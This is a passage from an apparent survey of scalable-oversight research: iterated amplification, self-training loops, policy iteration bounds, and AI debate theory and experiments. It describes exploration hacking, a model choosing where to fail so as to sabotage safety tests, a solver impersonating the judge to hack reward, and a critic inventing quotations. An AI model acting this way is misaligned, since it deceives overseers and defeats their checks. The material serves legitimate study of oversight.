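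For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human ones.

Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the individual steps, which is what accumulating errors would produce. During training, people judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized, so a mistake from a lower level looked like a fact about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance. The model couldn't see the wider context and summarized this as a marriage proposal.

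More training on the upper levels did not help. Models trained only on the opening section of each book, with 10 to 13 passages and one summary of their summaries, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. On BookSum, a separate set of book summaries, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on opening sections scored 43.2 for word overlap with the reference summaries, and the one trained on the whole tree scored 41.5. The final model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the previous one.

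One reason, Wu and colleagues suggest, is that the summaries the upper levels receive change whenever the model changes, so the old training data no longer match them. The team also never trained a model to turn a whole book into a summary in one step. The experiment therefore tested whether people can supervise a task in pieces, but not whether a model stays aligned through repeated distillation.

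### Longer loops in 2025 and 2026

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran a related loop for up to about 100 rounds. They first trained a small model on short problems with correct answers. In each later round, the model answered slightly longer problems and then trained on its own answers. The loop didn't split problems into parts, so it relied on the model's ability to generalize a little beyond its training data.

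| Task | Filter on the model's answers | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits reversed | none | about 84 | near-perfect at 100 digits, starting from 16 |
| Copying a string | none | about 100 | perfect beyond 120 characters, starting from 10 |
| Ordinary addition | none | 10 | breaks down after a few rounds |
| Ordinary addition | discard short answers | 60 | over 98% correct up to 70 digits, starting from 10 |
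| Multiplication | none | 7 | 13.7% correct on two 6-digit numbers |
| Multiplication | discard short answers and require four of five models to agree | 31 | near-perfect up to two 9-digit numbers |

Without a filter, ordinary addition still worked for the first few rounds, so a three-round test could have missed the breakdown. Requiring models to agree made the training labels much more accurate. Lee and colleagues trained five models separately from different random seeds, which made shared errors less likely than among copies of one model. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers on which at least four agreed were correct.

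When wrong answers were deliberately added, the model also tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after 5. If other loops behave this way, filtering matters most in the early rounds, which are the only rounds in a short run.

Some developers of language models now use Christiano's terms for rather different methods. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained by "iterated distillation and amplification". Amplification here means using more computation to produce an answer, for example by reasoning longer or checking several attempts. The model then learns to reach the improved answer more directly. The description doesn't include a person who combines subanswers, although the original argument for alignment depends on that person.

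Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that its largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek-R1 with 60% shorter reasoning. Neither announcement gives the number of rounds or the results of each, so they don't show how long the gains continue. *SAGE-32B* (2026) also uses the terms, but its teacher is an outside model from DeepSeek rather than an amplified copy of the student.

*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results by round. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.5% on the MATH benchmark before the first round, and 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after rounds one to four. The first two rounds produced 86% of the improvement between the starting score and the peak. The drop in the fourth round is small enough to be noise, but the last two rounds clearly added little.

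### Search with an exact score

Expert iteration uses a similar loop for games. A neural network guides a search ahead through possible moves, and learns to predict the moves that the search selects. The improved network then guides the next search. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go this way. In its three-day training run, it played 4.9 million games against itself and took 700,000 gradient steps.

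Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between AlphaGo Zero and amplification is that AlphaGo Zero has an external objective. The rules of Go determine who won each game. If the network overrates a position, it will tend to lose games from there, and those losses correct the estimate. In amplification, an overrated subanswer can become part of the next training target, and only the person combining the subanswers can catch it. AlphaGo Zero's long improvement is therefore weak evidence that amplification could keep improving for as long.

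### Worst cases of policy iteration

Expert iteration is a learned, approximate relative of policy iteration, for which exact theorems exist. Policy iteration solves Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. Delaying a reward by one step multiplies its value by γ, the discount factor. Each round of Howard's 1960 version computes the long-run value of every state under the current policy, then switches all states at once, each to the action that looks best under those values.

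Policy iteration never makes the policy worse, and it stops only at an optimal one. Textbooks have long noted that it usually takes few rounds to get there. A standard bound partly explains this. Each round multiplies the largest gap between the current and the best possible values by at most the discount factor γ, so halving that gap takes at most 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

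Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, show how bad things can get when γ is allowed to approach 1. They construct problems in which every action has a certain outcome and no state has more than two actions. The successive policies count upwards in binary and take five rounds to add one. With d binary digits, the problem has 118d + 9 states, and halving the initial gap at one particular state takes more than

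5 · 2^(d−2)

rounds. That is more than 1,280 rounds for 1,189 states and more than 1.3 million for 2,369 states.

The slowness comes from switching the actions in all states at once, because each switch relies on values that the other switches make out of date. Dantzig's rule changes the action only in the state with the largest immediate improvement, then recomputes the values. On deterministic problems, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

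The theorem is consistent with policy iteration being fast in practice. In the example with 1,189 states, γ is within 10⁻⁷¹⁵ of 1, and for any fixed γ the number of rounds is polynomial. The theorem shows that Howard's method doesn't always make quick progress, but not how often it is slow. For a particular task, measuring the improvement over the first few rounds would be more informative, though it can't rule out a later stall.

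These theorems also assume exact values, which a neural network can't provide. If each estimate may be off by δ, a standard bound on the gap that remains after unlimited rounds is

2γδ / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where values range from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100 and the bound is 198, so an estimation error of one ten-thousandth of the range makes the bound vacuous.

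## Debate training and the honest equilibrium

In iterated amplification, only the person combining the subanswers can catch a wrong one, whereas debate rewards a second model for finding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a zero-sum game in which one model answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a human judge picks the winner after several turns. The hope is that an opponent can always expose a false answer, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

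A complete argument for an answer is a tree of claims. If each claim rests on ten others and the tree is six levels deep, it ends in a million small claims. The judge reads only one path through the tree, and the debaters choose that path by deciding which claims to dispute. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can tell from that path who would have won the whole argument.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Buhl and colleagues cite a stronger result that adds cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A debater can question another copy of the opponent, which exposes contradictory answers. With perfect play, the judge can then settle any question in NEXP, where a proof of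 the answer may be exponentially long. Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, the opponent has to pick a range that contains one, and there is no known efficient method for finding it. If each chosen range is split the same way, and one range in ten contains a factor at each of six levels, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time.

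This is an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can locate it. Such arguments also came up in debates between people. They don't contradict the theorems, since a debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number. But when computing power is limited, the honest strategy may not be an equilibrium, and longer training would then make the dishonest strategy more reliable. The UK AI Security Institute therefore says that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty unless someone solves this problem.

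Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. This gives up debate's main efficiency gain, which was that the judge and debaters only had to follow one path through the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. A prover argues for an answer, and an estimator only assigns probabilities:

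1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims and bets that the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. The bet pays according to the difference between the claim's old probability and the one these new probabilities imply.
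4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement settles the last bet.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance. A prover that can't find the false subclaim gains nothing on average by betting against these estimates. If it picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time.

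An estimator could give the same probabilities for a sound argument, in which all ten subclaims are true. The prover then gains 0.1 by betting that 90% is too low. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in every round so that this small gain can outweigh earlier losses.

ρ is larger when the argument is more fragile. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that we conclude a drug works if most of six studies support it, and four do. Overturning one of those four at random makes each of them wrong 25% of the time and always removes the majority, so ρ = 4.

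The main theorem has two parts for a tree of depth d. If the prover can answer every subclaim and the tree is stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. And for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where a smaller η requires a larger estimator. If the only available arguments are unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, so the method becomes less useful but doesn't reward false answers. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead of conditional ones.

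It follows that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium in which it commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Here ε is the tolerated error, and "approximate" means that neither side could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy.

That tolerance is very small. Suppose every claim resembles the drug example, with q = 6, ρ = 4 and d = 3. Guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires ε = 0.01, so neither player must be able to gain more than 0.00004 in a game where a single bet can pay up to 1. At the 1/√T rate common in self-play theorems, with a constant of one, this would take about 655 million rounds.

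For a question of n bits, the estimator's size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², counting each use of the prover as one step. With n = 1,000 and the hidden constant set to one, this is about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps, while the tree has only 216 claims at the bottom. A deeper tree wouldn't help in this example, because each extra level multiplies the estimator's bound by at least 16 but the number of bottom claims by only 6. The protocol helps only when arguments are wide and very stable. A trained estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

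Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training succeeded from the prover's average payoff. In this example, an always-correct prover earns at least 0.0039, and a strong enough estimator limits a prover that is right 90% of the time to about 0.0035. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, a difference this small would equal two standard errors only after about 26 million debates, each ending in a human or simulated judgement.

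### A safety case that starts from equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could use such a theorem to argue that a system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper, and is then reset. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
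2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. With continued training during use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim has three parts. First, efficient models that play the equilibrium must exist, which a proof could show. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve through small changes. A levelling reward curve and sensible-looking outputs would support this. Third, the local equilibrium must be approximately global, so that neither side could do much better with a very different strategy.

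The evidence for the third part is weak. Buhl and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium can be computed quickly when a table lists every strategy, but a language model's strategies don't fit in a table. They also suspect that turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments could require very large trees, which would slow training.

Their main worry is exploration hacking, where a model avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a critic might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. If a model uses a strategy once in a billion attempts, a training run with 5.3 million samples, as many as R1-Zero's, has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. The reward curve would level off as it would at a true equilibrium.

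The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, or evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get them yet. One proposal is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent to see whether the prover's reward falls. Another is to estimate what more exploration would find by taking the best of many samples from a trusted model. Both can reveal a missed strategy but can't rule one out, since the opponent or trusted model may have missed it too. If that model starts from the same weights as the prover, it may even avoid the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues also suggest looking inside the network and studying models deliberately trained to hold back.

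The second claim holds only if human judges make no large systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. Rhetorical tricks such as jargon, padding and fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect, but training would also select for tricks that work.

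Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong case from the sketch with current techniques. They don't know how to show that real research questions have stable arguments, and exploration and human error are also unresolved problems.

### Where the remaining errors fall

Even a successful proof usually allows an error rate ε. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the same distribution as the data. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model might instead choose where to fail.

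Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, which allows 100 errors. Fifty of the decisions determine whether a safety test is valid. If errors fall at random, the chance that ten or more of those 50 are wrong is less than one in ten billion. A model that chooses its errors can get all 50 wrong and have 50 errors left over. An audit of 500 random decisions would find about five errors in either case.

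Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error. They ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a research project, and require that the model can't take that many before the next reset. But with an average error rate of 1% over ten runs of 1,000 decisions, all 100 errors could occur in one run. Resets make it harder for the model to coordinate across runs, but it could still save its errors for a question it recognizes as important.

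In the sketch, a second copy of the model also checks each finished paper in several separate debates, and the paper must pass all of them. Like voting among copies of one model, repeating the debates can't catch a false claim that judges always accept.

Continued training limits the damage in low-stakes use, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm. Let ρ now stand for the most harm a single decision can do, k for the number of decisions between updates, and T for the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is

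O(ρk√T)

If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The table shows both terms in units of ρ, with hidden constants set to one.

| Decisions T | k√T, for k = 10 | ε′T, for ε′ = 1% | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

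The first term is vacuous until T exceeds k², so with updates every 100 decisions, it rules nothing out for the first 10,000 decisions. Later, the error rate dominates and the loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If one decision could be catastrophic, ρ is so large that the bound is too weak to be useful at any T.

### Experiments that only prompted the debaters

Most debate experiments test whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters to win. In a 2024 study, Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the gain in the first study probably came from the quotations themselves.

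*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table compares this setup with a baseline in which the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

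| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2, not significant |

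Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. After the debate, the human judges would still have rewarded the wrong side 42%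 of the time, and the debaters had not been trained to exploit them.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling many answers and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting answers without a critic raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no measurable further gain. The study used only 28 questions and mostly took the best of ten samples, which shifts the model's output distribution by at most 1.4 nats, so it provides little evidence about play near an equilibrium.

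### Experiments that trained the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters with a variant of DPO. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge could see the story only through the debaters' quotations, so the result does not show whether training helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

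In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The main run used a 1-billion-parameter model in each role and lasted up to 100 iterations. They updated the estimator in every iteration but the prover only in every fifth, so the prover received at most 20 updates. A run with 8-billion-parameter models lasted 120 iterations and took four days.

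After 20 updates, the prover had hardly moved from its starting policy, and the estimator's accuracy had stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't carry over to gradient-based training. But we can learn almost nothing about the equilibrium from a prover that has changed so little. The estimator also learned from another model's verdicts on the subclaims instead of from the game's payoffs, so the run didn't closely follow the theorem's setup.

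The strongest evidence comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker, frozen model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. Each training step used new debates, so each step was also a round. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

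| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with and without a critic differed more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off around 40% of the way through training and stayed level. This stability matters on tasks without known answers, where a developer can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

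Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the players were still improving. They matched each solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and each critic against solvers chosen the same way. After about 40% of the run, neither side made consistent progress, and the two didn't clearly cycle. Buhl and colleagues want this kind of evidence for a local equilibrium.

It doesn't show that the equilibrium is global or honest. Training on correct answers scored 2.6 points higher than debate, so the model could have learned to solve more problems. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for successful attacks. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work.

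The stability also depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. Without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict what the players can do. In a concurrent study they describe, the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver's accuracy rose.
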